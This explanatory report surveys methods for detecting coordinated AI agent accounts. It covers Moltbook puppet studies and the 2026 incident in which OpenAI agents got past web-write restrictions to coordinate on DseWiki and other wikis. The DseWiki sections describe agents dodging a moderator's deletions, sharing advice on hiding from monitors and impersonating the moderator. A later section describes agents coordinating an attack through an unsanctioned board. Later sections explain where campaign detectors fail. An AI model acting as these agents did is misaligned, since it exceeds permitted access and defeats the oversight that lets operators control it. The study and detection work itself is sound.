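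In August, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) reported an even higher figure in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*. They looked for coordinated "puppet" accounts among 174,458 active agents using four signals: abnormal traffic, bursts of activity, duplicate content and synchronised posting. They found at least one signal in 66.1% of the agents.

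The result from Lu and colleagues doesn't confirm Li's 54.8%, although both suggest that most of the accounts were not what they seemed. Li classified accounts by how irregularly they posted, while Lu and colleagues also counted copying and synchronised activity, and included many accounts that Li would have left out. An agent that repeats a popular template at the same hour as thousands of others could be classified as a puppet by one method and as autonomous by the other.

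Flagging an account for any one of four signals also produces more false positives. If each signal independently flagged 5% of ordinary accounts by mistake, the four together would flag about 18.5% of them. Some of the signals are common on Moltbook for other reasons. For example, duplicate posts, which made up about a third of Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, could result from similar prompts.

Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether puppets explained why a few accounts dominated Moltbook's discussions, and they didn't need an accurate list of puppets for that. Removing the flagged accounts cut the average discussion from 9.9 participants to 5.5, but activity remained very unequal, as it did under stricter definitions of a puppet. This is reasonable evidence that puppets alone didn't explain the inequality, but no independent evidence supports the estimate that 66.1% of accounts were puppets.

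### Comparing groups of accounts

Zerhoudi and colleagues conjecture that, as far as observers who see only public activity can tell, a private instruction could lie behind any single post. A platform that could read the instructions might do better. For everyone else, they propose comparing groups of agents that are defined by something other than the behaviour under study.

They ranked agents by signs of an established account, such as a verified email address, a linked owner and a good reputation score, and compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The established group posted at clearly less regular times, averaging −0.02 on a scale where a perfectly regular account scores −1 and one that posts at random moments scores about 0. The other group averaged −0.33. By the standard formula, these scores correspond to coefficients of variation of about 0.95 and 0.5.

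Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the established agents as more spontaneous. By Li's reasoning, the same irregularity would suggest more human influence. The comparison can't show which interpretation is right, because no one knows how much people directed either group. Record length may also explain part of the gap between the groups' scores. One-off activity was much more common in the less established group, and short records tend to produce lower scores even when posting is random.

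Comparisons between agents and people have more reliable labels, but agents can look surprisingly like people in aggregate. De Marzo and colleagues found that Moltbook posts gained comments quickly at first and then more slowly, a pattern much like the one earlier researchers had found on Twitter. That curve alone would give little reason to suspect that the site was full of agents.

Votes were more distinctive. On Moltbook, a discussion with ten times as many comments received only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit the two rise roughly in proportion. The difference held when De Marzo and colleagues compared posts of similar age from accounts of similar standing. An observer might therefore search a human site for discussions with unusually few upvotes for their number of comments. But Moltbook and Reddit differ in more than their users, and no one has tested the ratio on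 a site where people and agents mix.

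## How were thousands of unannounced agents found on public wikis in 2026?

Moltbook was a site for agents, so nobody had to discover them there. In the spring of 2026, thousands of agents also began writing on a little-used German wiki meant for people, and outsiders did not recognise them until late August. Researchers found them by guessing where agents might be able to post and reading what was there. A later statistical test on the same posts first seemed to give strong evidence of coordination, but only because it was set up incorrectly.

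### Six weeks on a dormant wiki

DseWiki, a wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. They were working on timed research questions and could read the web but were not supposed to be able to write to it. They got past that restriction and used the wiki to pass each other answers.

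Willison (2026) gives the main dates in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. On 11 May, agents posted "test link" edits on a practice page at UseModWiki. On 24 May, they began posting lists of links on another wiki, DseWiki. A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and started deleting them as spam. Activity jumped on 16 June, and over the next week agents made about 13,000 edits, more than one a minute, day and night.

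The agents adapted to the deletions. On 19 June, one noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. Agents then made backup copies whose names began with ZZZ, which the moderator would reach last. They also kept vandalising the front page, and the moderator restored it at least nine times. The activity suddenly stopped on 22 June, apart from one more flurry on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

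Published totals differ because they cover different things. The researchers counted roughly 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, about 17,000 of them on DseWiki, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 3,700 distinct names. The number of agents could be higher or lower, because the agents named themselves and could have used several names each or shared the same one.

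### Guessing where agents could write

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the agents and published their report on 4 September as the Nightingale Collective. In July, other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the group wanted to know whether more agents were loose on the internet. They tried several methods. In the one that worked, they first asked Kimi K3, a language model, what kinds of software might still be writable by agents with restricted web access. Its answers included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for specific examples, UseModWiki was second on its list of wikis.

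This approach avoided the base-rate problem because agents made nearly all the recent edits on DseWiki, whereas on a busy site they would have been a small share of the visitors. In the earlier example, only 1% of accounts were agents, so only 15% of the accounts the test flagged were agents. On a site where agents write 99% of the posts, more than 99.9% of the posts flagged by a test with the same error rates would be written by agents.

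The researchers hardly needed a test to identify the agents. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers recognised them by their superhuman speed and intense focus on technical questions. The users also called themselves and each other agents.

How the agents found the wiki is still unclear. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents that used it, so that later copies of the model had already learned its location. In that case, many agents could have arrived at the same obscure site without anyone telling them about it, so their arrival together would be weak evidence of an agreement. The messages they exchanged there are much stronger evidence of coordination.

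### What tied the posts to OpenAI

About half the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", suggested a link to OpenAI. Anyone could have chosen those names, so the researchers looked for other evidence. The tasks resembled the questions AI companies use to train and test models, which suggested that an AI developer was involved but didn't show which one.

Network addresses gave some evidence of where the agents came from. Researchers traced 98.5% of the suspected DseWiki edits to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. They also found traffic from ChatGPT-User, the service OpenAI uses to fetch web pages. Outsiders can't easily check the Azure figure because the researchers removed exposed internet addresses from the data before releasing it.

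The strongest evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was a series of visits from addresses associated with the company. Few people had reason to look at a dormant German wiki before the story broke. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after such visits, which the researchers took to mean that employees had found the agents and shut them down. Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits by employees after the episode. Neither account proves who stopped the agents, but the visits are hard to explain if OpenAI had nothing to do with the agents.

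An OpenAI spokesperson first said the company could not respond to a report it had not been allowed to review. On 5 September, the day after the report was published, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and said more transparency was needed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company called the incident misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such events and promised a framework within weeks.

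OpenAI did not say when it learned of the incident. Reuters' sources said officials had known for weeks and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when it arrived.

OpenAI confirmed that the accounts were its own, an admission that most research on hidden accounts lacks. But it did not verify every post that the researchers had attributed to agents, or the many other sites that people soon began to report.

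### Following names and phrases to other sites

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing more sites within hours of the report. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and reused phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By 10 September, he and other volunteers in a chat group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, most with only a few posts. Much of the activity had not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers had not tied most of the sites to any company. The original researchers added ten sites to their report.

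*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes close to 30 edits that agents made to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, leaving links to help each other. On simple text-sharing sites, agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested a single news address tens of thousands of times.

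As with shared links, rare matches are the best evidence, such as a page title like "ZZZDataUSAConstructionWageLive". Matches dated after the agents' names became public are weaker evidence, because anyone could have copied the names. The method misses agents that used different names or wording, so the number of sites found is not an estimate of the total.

Later investigators used other records and found activity over a longer period. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified about 30,000 scans on a web security service, dated between November 2025 and September 2026, that may have come from agents. They linked at least some of these scans to the groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. They found evidence of agents from 6 March onwards, but the earliest scans might have had another source.

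Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the forensics company Asymmetric Security found agents had collected data from 55 websites between March and September. Most of the data was public. Collecting data doesn't require agents to communicate with each other.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems. It found unpublished edits, attempts to misuse a citation tool and millions of automated requests, and attributed them all to OpenAI's agents (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Other agents, which it thought were probably also OpenAI's, had written notes about their tasks in a shared notepad. It found no evidence that agents had used its sites to coordinate. The foundation was concerned about how much effort the investigation had taken, even with access to its own records.

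### A test that could only find coordination

The DseWiki data gave researchers a rare chance to try a coordination test on agents that had clearly communicated. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, October 2026) analysed the released files, which contained 14,591 revisions and 3,103 labelled agents.

Murtuza's test took pairs of revisions made close together in time on the same page and counted how many were mixed, meaning that two different agents had made them. It then shuffled the agents' names among the revisions many times to show how many mixed pairs would occur by chance. If agents were gathering on the same pages, the real data should have more mixed pairs than the shuffled data.

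The first run seemed to show that, with all 2,286,667 pairs mixed and a p-value of about 0.0005, but the test was meaningless because the program had already discarded every pair in which one agent made both revisions. That filter would make sense for drawing a network of links between different agents.

Suppose ten agents make 20 edits each on a wiki with 100 pages, and each page receives two edits on the same day. On 60 pages one agent makes both edits, and on the other 40 two agents make one each. After the computer shuffles the names among all 200 edits, the chance that a given page has edits from two different agents is 180/199, or about 90%.

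| Pairs included in the test | Number of pairs | Mixed pairs | Mixed pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Only pairs with different authors | 40 | 40 | 36 |

Among all pairs of edits, far fewer are mixed (made under two different names) than chance would produce, so these agents mostly worked alone. The filter keeps only the mixed pairs, which leaves 40. Shuffling the names can put the same name on both edits in a pair, so it can lower the number of mixed pairs but never raise it above 40. All 40 stay mixed in only about 2% of shuffles, so the filtered test shows statistically significant coordination even though the agents mostly kept to their own pages.

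With millions of pairs, practically every shuffle will put the same name on both sides of at least one pair, so the real count will always be higher than the shuffled ones. The p-value will then be the minimum possible for the number of shuffles. For 2,000 shuffles, that is 1/2,001, the 0.0005 that Murtuza obtained. Agents that ignored each other entirely would have produced the same p-value.

Murtuza noticed the error only because the number of mixed pairs equalled the total number of pairs. A less complete filter might have left a few single-author pairs, making the result look more believable.

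### The corrected result

For the corrected test, Murtuza chose the pairs without looking at who made the revisions. The main version covered revisions within 24 hours of each other by the 606 agents with at least five edits, and left out eight very busy pages. Of 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55%) were mixed, significantly fewer than in the shuffled data (p ≈ 0.001). The agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page, often to build long lists of links.

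The direction of the result was the same whichever agents Murtuza included. The mixed share was 94.4% with no minimum number of edits and fell to 78.7% among agents with at least ten edits, presumably because the busiest agents returned to their own pages more often.

The test had little chance of detecting cooperation, so this result isn't evidence that the agents worked independently. If 606 agents are equally active and edit pages at random, about 99.8% of pairs will be mixed. Cooperation could raise that share by only 0.2 percentage points, while ordinary editing sessions can lower it by much more. Murtuza also cautions that the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination. It would be more informative to check whether the same two agents repeatedly edited the same pages, as similarity networks do.

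The text of the posts left much less doubt. Murtuza classified 4,320 of the 13,692 revisions in the main analysis (31.6%) as messages between agents. A typical one read "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort", where R3 meant the third round of questions. Agents can send thousands of these messages while also spending long sessions on their own pages. A single statistic for the whole wiki mostly reflects those sessions.

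Murtuza's first search found only 33 messages because it looked for words such as "message", "send" and "reply", while the agents had their own vocabulary. "Relay" appeared in 2,868 revisions, and 3,592 revisions ended with an agent's signature. When Murtuza checked 132 of the revisions classified as messages, every one contained at least one of the more distinctive terms. This suggests that false positives were rare, but it doesn't show how many messages the new word list missed.

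The agent labels add further uncertainty. If they follow the names agents chose for themselves, an agent that changed its name between two edits would create a false mixed pair, and two agents sharing a name would hide a real mixed pair.

### Busy pages and missing data

Murtuza left eight of the 2,655 pages out of the main test. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of edits, so including these pages raised the total from 27,162 to 556,513 pairs, about 95% of which came from the eight pages. The mixed share rose from 88.55% to 95.17%.

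Such pages attract nearly every visitor, so agents can meet there without arranging to. Murtuza first removed all eight from the entire study. This discarded some of the most important evidence, because one of them was almost certainly the front page, where 342 agents had made 2,327 revisions during their fight with the moderator. Murtuza later excluded the eight pages only from analyses that compared pairs.

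Several other mistakes made real behaviour disappear from the results:

- The program gave each revision only the first label that fitted. It checked early for a very common pattern, another agent having edited the page in the previous 24 hours, and so found no cases at all of four rarer behaviours.
- It removed agents with few edits before looking for responses to deletions, although many of the agents that responded had appeared only once or twice.
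- Two files wrote page names differently, so none of the 5,217 deletions matched a page. Correcting the names matched 3,969 of them.
- A standard tool for reading dates silently dropped some valid ones.

After these corrections, the program still found no agents restoring deleted pages, because it looked for an event called "recreate" that the data did not contain. Another label linked 62 revisions by 53 agents to the deletions they had reversed. The same moderator had made all the deletions. This is good evidence that many agents persisted after a deletion, although it doesn't show that they had agreed to do so.

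Murtuza also compared each page's activity in the week before a deletion with the week after. Pages had 0.6 fewer revisions on average in the week after, with a p-value of about 10^−107. Murtuza interprets this as a sign that deletion usually discouraged further activity. The p-value is strong evidence that activity fell, but it doesn't show that deletion was the cause. The moderator was deleting pages on which agents had recently posted, so activity was likely to fall anyway. Nearly all activity also stopped on 22 June, which would have produced a fall on pages deleted in the week before that date.

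### The message board inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident in July involved a different group of OpenAI's agents and a different kind of evidence. These agents were taking a cybersecurity test and used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate their attack. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on the period from 7 to 13 July.

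The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, all supposed to be isolated from one another. Willison notes that the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that began on 8 July, so those on the board were a small minority.

The investigators inside the company could also read some of the agents' reasoning, including one agent's excitement at discovering the others. The DseWiki researchers had only posts and server records, so they could show what agents had told each other, but not how many agents had read a message or how many had declined to take part.

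The inside investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and critics quoted by Nolan objected that OpenAI had set the terms. The figure of 1,200 therefore covers one message board over about a week, not all the unauthorised communication among OpenAI's agents. The attack went unnoticed for more than a week, so access to internal systems had not guaranteed early detection.

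### Agents that were easy to recognise

The agents on DseWiki shared advice on hiding their behaviour from human monitors, and Murtuza mentions an attempt to impersonate the moderator with a username containing a lookalike Cyrillic letter. But most made no effort to pass as people. They called themselves agents, often used OpenAI's name, and discussed their tasks on public pages.

Stan (2026) points out in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that no monitoring system caught the agents. The moderator noticed the posts within ten days but treated them as spam. The outside researchers identified the agents nearly three months later by searching and reading. A later section discusses who could have recognised them sooner.

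A simple alarm would have worked on this wiki. If 20 edits in a decade were spread at random, three or more would fall in the same week about once in 2,000 years. Real edits come in clusters, so false alarms would be more common than that, but no ordinary cluster would come close to 13,000 edits in a week. But the alarm would have shown only that edits had surged, which the moderator already knew. Somebody still had to read the posts to tell LLM agents from an ordinary spam script.

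An alarm would have had more trouble detecting the agents on the chemistry wiki, because thirty edits in about two months could easily come from a class of students. The content of the edits revealed the agents. If an operator had told its agents to use ordinary names and write about chemistry, the volunteers' search would probably have missed them.

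## How well do these methods work against LLM agents that blend in?

The agents on the wikis were easy to recognise because most of them weren't trying to pass as people. Operators of influence campaigns want their accounts to pass, and it is much harder to find out how often they succeed. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant LLM-written campaigns in real data, so they know which accounts belong to the campaigns. Full simulations are weaker evidence because the ordinary users are simulated too. Campaigns caught in the wild have real operators, but we can't tell from them how many others went undetected.

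### How real campaigns came to light

Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter bots that used ChatGPT, because its operators carelessly let the bots post ChatGPT's refusals, which included phrases such as "as an AI language model". According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), the accounts' coordination also made them detectable, but the best AI-text classifiers of the time could not distinguish them from human accounts.

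A rare error can expose a large network. If one post in 1,000 is a refusal and each account posts 100 times, each account has about a 10% chance of posting at least one refusal, so roughly 110 of the 1,140 accounts would be detectable. But this method finds only networks whose operators don't check what they post, and it can't show how many networks have more careful operators.

Nobody on Reddit publicly exposed the AI accounts that University of Zurich researchers ran there from late 2024 to early 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,700 LLM-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some accounts claimed invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers wrote that no user had raised the possibility that AI wrote the comments. Some readers may have suspected it and kept quiet. The researchers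 later told the moderators, who told the forum's users in April 2025. Without that disclosure, the experiment might never have become known.

In September 2026, the New York Times reported on campaigns from China, Iran and Israel in which LLM agents handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. According to a reprint of the story, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), the operators used open Chinese models and in most cases had switched off the safeguards. US intelligence, technology companies and security researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and the two Israeli ones to private companies. The story describes the campaigns as crude but doesn't explain what first exposed them.

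The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and had nearly 80,000 followers. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes what is probably the same network, with only four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*, a report by the advocacy group Combat Antisemitism Movement, puts the Instagram following at about 79,400, or some 2,600 per account. An earlier Iranian network had about 300 accounts and pages. The Record reports that Meta detected it in late 2025 through coordinated behaviour and links to Iranian operations Meta already knew about.

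Reports conflict about what the Israeli company IntelEye did. A US official told the Times that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts, which commented on the coming Israeli election. In The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, a co-founder says that the company bought 10,000 accounts, only about 1,000 of which worked, and that it was doing defensive research, not running an influence campaign.

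Investigators could estimate how many campaigns they are missing by comparing two independent searches, as ecologists do to count fish. Suppose one search finds 60 campaigns, the other finds 40, and 20 appear in both. The second search then found a third of the campaigns that the first one found. If it also found a third of all campaigns, there are about 120 in total, and since the two searches found 80 between them, about 40 remain hidden. But if both searches look for careless mistakes, their results will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out any campaign that neither search could detect.

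### Campaigns planted in real Telegram data

Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this problem by creating the campaigns themselves. They took messages from up to 195 real Telegram channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts, then added groups of 5, 10 or 20 artificial channels. Each artificial channel imitated the voice of a real one. It published ten ordinary news posts a day and, in most versions, four posts that promoted a fictional claim. The researchers generated 20 kinds of campaign three times each.

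They tested five detectors, each for a different kind of similarity between channels. The table gives each detector's AUROC, where 0.5 is the score for guessing.

| Detector looks for | Campaigns that suited it | Campaigns that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Simultaneous posts | Posts within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
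| Shared links | Posts with the same link: 1.00 | Posts without links: no useful signal |
| Similar wording | Reworded claims about named organisations: 0.86–0.93 | Reworded vague rumours: 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One campaign post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

The detectors for identical text, simultaneous posts and shared links worked only on campaigns that did exactly those things. A detector that compared meanings worked much better. It used a language model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. It found every campaign that posted four times a day, whatever the wording, timing or language.

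Quiet campaigns were much harder to find. The detector's AUROC was still 0.87 for the hardest one, in which each channel posted a vague claim once a day in its own voice. But among the ten highest-scoring channels in each of the three versions, only one of the 30 belonged to the campaign. Picking channels at random would have found one or two. The campaign's channels ranked above most ordinary channels but below the ordinary channels that most resembled each other, and an analyst looks only at the top of the list.

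The scoring formula explains much of this. For each pair of channels, the detector counts the pairs of similar posts and divides by the channels' typical output. A channel's score is the sum of its five highest pair scores. If two channels in the louder campaign match on all four claims each day, out of 14 posts, their pair score is 4/14, and five such scores total about 1.4. The quiet campaign's channels make one claim among 11 posts, so five matches total only about 0.45. In an ordinary week, 10% of the real channels scored above 0.44. Even if the quiet campaign's channels always matched each other, around 20 ordinary channels would score at least as high.

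Lowering the threshold to catch agents that blend in produces too many false positives. To catch eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign to detect, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary channels, or about 32 of 195. Only a fifth of the flagged channels would then belong to the campaign. For the more conspicuous campaigns, catching the same share meant flagging at most 0.3% of ordinary channels.

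The false positives fell mostly on certain groups. At the 80% threshold for the hardest campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 29% of channels that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector for similar wording had a different bias and flagged five of only eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Channels that relay the same agencies or official sources naturally repeat each other. A platform that used these detectors to suspend accounts could therefore silence one political community far more than another.

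These results are the strongest available on LLM-written campaigns because the campaign channels are known with certainty and the surrounding channels are real. Results on a real campaign may still be better or worse. The artificial channels had only two weeks of history, while real operators often use older accounts. On the other hand, the test population was only about 200 channels, far fewer than on a platform. If ten campaign channels were hidden among 20,000, a 16.6% false positive rate would produce more than 3,300 false alarms.

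### When software plays the crowd

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which LLM agents ran the ordinary channels. Every detector failed there, including the one that compared the meanings of posts. That detector had been perfect on a campaign of reworded posts in the real data, but its AUROC on a similar campaign in the simulation was about 0.6.

The campaign channels published more ordinary posts in the simulation, which diluted the signal, but the main cause was that the ordinary agents wrote very similar posts, because they all ran on the same model and reacted to the same news. The median similarity score of an ordinary channel was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels. A group of channels that agreed with each other therefore did not stand out.

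This is a reason for caution when testing detectors in simulations, and it may also apply to real platforms in the future. If many people have chatbots write their posts, sincere users may resemble one another more, which would make campaigns harder to find. The simulation probably exaggerates this effect, since people use several models and tell them to write about different things. An algorithm could also distinguish the simulated posts from real ones by style, with an AUROC of 0.96, so the agents did not imitate people perfectly.

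*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Southern California simulation that tested whether agents would coordinate without anyone telling them how. On a small social network, ten agents ran a political campaign and 40 played ordinary users. The campaign agents had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. In one version they knew only this goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met every five rounds to agree on a strategy. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

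| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Agents that knew who their teammates were coordinated nearly as closely as agents that planned together. The version with only a shared goal is more interesting for detection, because 82% of the agents' re-shares went to teammates even though none of them knew who the others were. Picking accounts at random would have produced about 18%, since each agent had nine teammates among the 49 other agents. An observer looking for groups that amplify each other would have found them, even with no messages or central commands to intercept. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda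 Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports consistent results with 500 agents.

However, these agents were not told to blend in. Their goal was to make one hashtag as visible as possible, which is easy to detect. They also shared the same basic instructions, while the ordinary agents had profiles based on real Twitter users. Some of the similarity between their posts could therefore come from their prompts, and a campaign that gave each agent a different character might produce less similar posts. The simulation is good evidence that LLM agents can coordinate by themselves, but weak evidence that a platform could catch agents that try to hide their coordination.

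### New detectors and old botnets

Detectors trained on older bots do worse on LLM-driven ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis cite BotSim, a simulated botnet run by LLMs, on which such detectors lost accuracy. Researchers have responded by training new detectors on LLM-driven bots, and they report high accuracy. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined profile details, AI-text scores and the order in which an account posted, replied and retweeted. Its reported accuracy was 98.46% and 97.50% on two datasets.

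The datasets were fox8 and BotSim accounts, so neither result shows how well the detector would work against 2026 models. Fox8 is also a fairly easy test, since simple checks for shared retweets or synchronised activity already worked almost perfectly on it.

The fox8 dataset may also contain a shortcut like the earthquake tweets in cresci-2017. Its human accounts came from four older collections, none later than 2019, while researchers discovered its bots in 2023. Any account in the dataset created after 2019 must therefore be a bot, and the detector uses creation date as one of its inputs. How much this helped the detector depends on how many of the bots were created after 2019. A better test would be to train the detector on one botnet and try it on another, with human and bot accounts from the same period.

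Even if the accuracy held up on a real platform where 1% of accounts were bots, only 39% of the flagged accounts would be bots. This assumes the 1.54% error rate applies equally to bots and people.

People are unlikely to correct the detectors' mistakes, since participants improved little in the earlier experiment with adaptive bots. Those bots learned to change their behaviour during the experiment, whereas the fox8 training data covers only one network's behaviour in one period.

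### Signs that a campaign can't easily lose

Repeated text, rigid timing and thin profiles were useful signals because variety used to take work. An LLM can vary text with little effort, and fake profiles are becoming more detailed too. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network whose invented people had AI-generated photos, videos, biographies and research articles. Every deceptive network in the report used generative AI in some way. A year earlier, Meta had judged that its behavioural and technical defences remained robust against AI, but it now considers the trend worth close attention.

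Other signs are harder to remove because the campaign depends on them. One is a shared target, such as a candidate, hashtag or group of journalists, which also helps investigators narrow their search. Under the formula for small groups given earlier, a fast search for 35 coordinated accounts among a million would need a typical p-value of about 6 in 100 trillion for each pair. If investigators could limit the search to 10,000 accounts that regularly contacted the same politicians and journalists, about 0.02 would be enough. The formula is only a rough guide at this size, but the difference is large.

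Shared infrastructure can also link accounts. Accounts need devices, internet connections and often websites to promote, and operators tend to reuse them. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, split into several smaller ones in 2026. One of these used new accounts and posed as local news outlets, but still sent readers through the kind of complicated redirects Meta had documented in 2023 and 2024. Meta also found that Doppelganger and a network run by ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government, had hired the same contractor.

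LLM agents need accounts to post from, and their operators may buy them. If IntelEye's figures are right, nine in ten of the accounts it bought did not work. Accounts bought in bulk may also share traces from their creation, whatever personality an LLM later gives them. Meta describes a similar division of labour among scammers, some of whom create accounts for others to use. It found that each handover gave investigators another chance to detect the operation, even before the accounts had posted anything.

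Shared infrastructure can mislead too, since unrelated people use the same hosting companies and link shorteners. Much of it is also visible only to the platform. The company that supplies the model may have its own evidence. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had disrupted a Russian and an Iranian operation that used fictitious journalists and a think tank. But a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no such evidence.

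### Must an effective campaign leave a correlation?

The case for detecting even well-disguised campaigns is that a campaign has to push in some direction to change anything. If its accounts acted no differently from people on average, they would not shift the balance of a debate. An effective campaign should therefore leave some excess agreement, however natural each post looks. The USC researchers apply this argument when they recommend looking for accounts with no obvious connection that share content, reinforce each other quickly and repeat the same story.

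Suppose people post 10,000 comments on a proposal and half support it. To raise the share in favour to 52%, a campaign must add about 417 supportive comments. If 417 different accounts each post one, in different words, none of them has to look suspicious. But the total in favour will be about four standard deviations higher than expected if commenters were evenly divided. An observer who knew that people were evenly divided would be nearly certain that something had changed.

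A campaign that changes the totals leaves a trace in them, but that trace doesn't necessarily look different from sincere opinion. An observer who sees support rise from 50% to 52% rarely knows whether the rise is real, because a good speech that won over real people would produce the same totals. To distinguish the two, the observer needs other evidence, such as links between the accounts or a comparison group that the campaign didn't reach.

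Slow campaigns weaken the argument in a different way. If the 417 comments appeared over ten weeks, with 10,000 human comments each week, the surplus would fall to about 1.3 standard deviations and the share in favour would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. A campaign meant to dominate a debate or make a topic trend therefore loses influence as it becomes harder to detect. But the effects of persuasion can accumulate while the weekly trace stays small, because someone who changed their mind in the first week may still hold the new opinion in the tenth.

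A change can matter even when it is smaller than the ordinary error in the data. If one candidate leads a poll of 1,600 people by 808 to 792, seventeen fake respondents could reverse the result. Nobody could detect them from the totals, because the standard error of each candidate's count is 20. They may also be hard to detect one at a time. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which survey companies use to catch bots and careless people. A survey company could still look for shared devices or payment details.

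Accounts can also influence people without agreeing with each other. On r/changemyview, the Zurich accounts argued against whatever each person believed. Users there award a "delta" to someone who changes their mind, and the accounts earned more than 100 without having to promote a common cause. IntelEye's accounts posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu, so counting opinions might have shown no surplus on either side. But they shared a subject, so an observer could have looked for unusual activity around the election instead.

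A successful campaign can make innocent people look like members. In the simulated Telegram, 10 to 15 ordinary channels repeated the campaign's claims in their own words when some ordinary channels could see its posts, and none did when the posts were hidden from them all. In the runs with reworded posts, the detector that compared meanings flagged 64 to 66 ordinary channels, 11 of which had picked up the campaign's claims. These 11 resembled the campaign because it had persuaded or prompted them. Removing everyone in such a cluster would punish the people the campaign had influenced.

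The argument therefore works best for campaigns that need many visible actions towards one measurable goal in a short time, such as making a hashtag trend. It works much less well for slow persuasion, narrow contests and personal conversations.

### Do these campaigns change opinions?

Researchers who warn of "AI swarms" expect LLM agents to turn occasional disinformation into constant manipulation that adapts to its audience and needs no central command. The USC simulation supports the claim that agents could organise themselves without such command, but it doesn't show that they would persuade people, since LLMs also played the audience. Ordinary agents re-shared the average campaign post 0.75 times when the campaign agents knew only their goal and 1.19 times when they planned together. But comments barely changed, and planning did not attract a more varied audience. The team also warns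 that an agent using the campaign's hashtag may not support the campaign.

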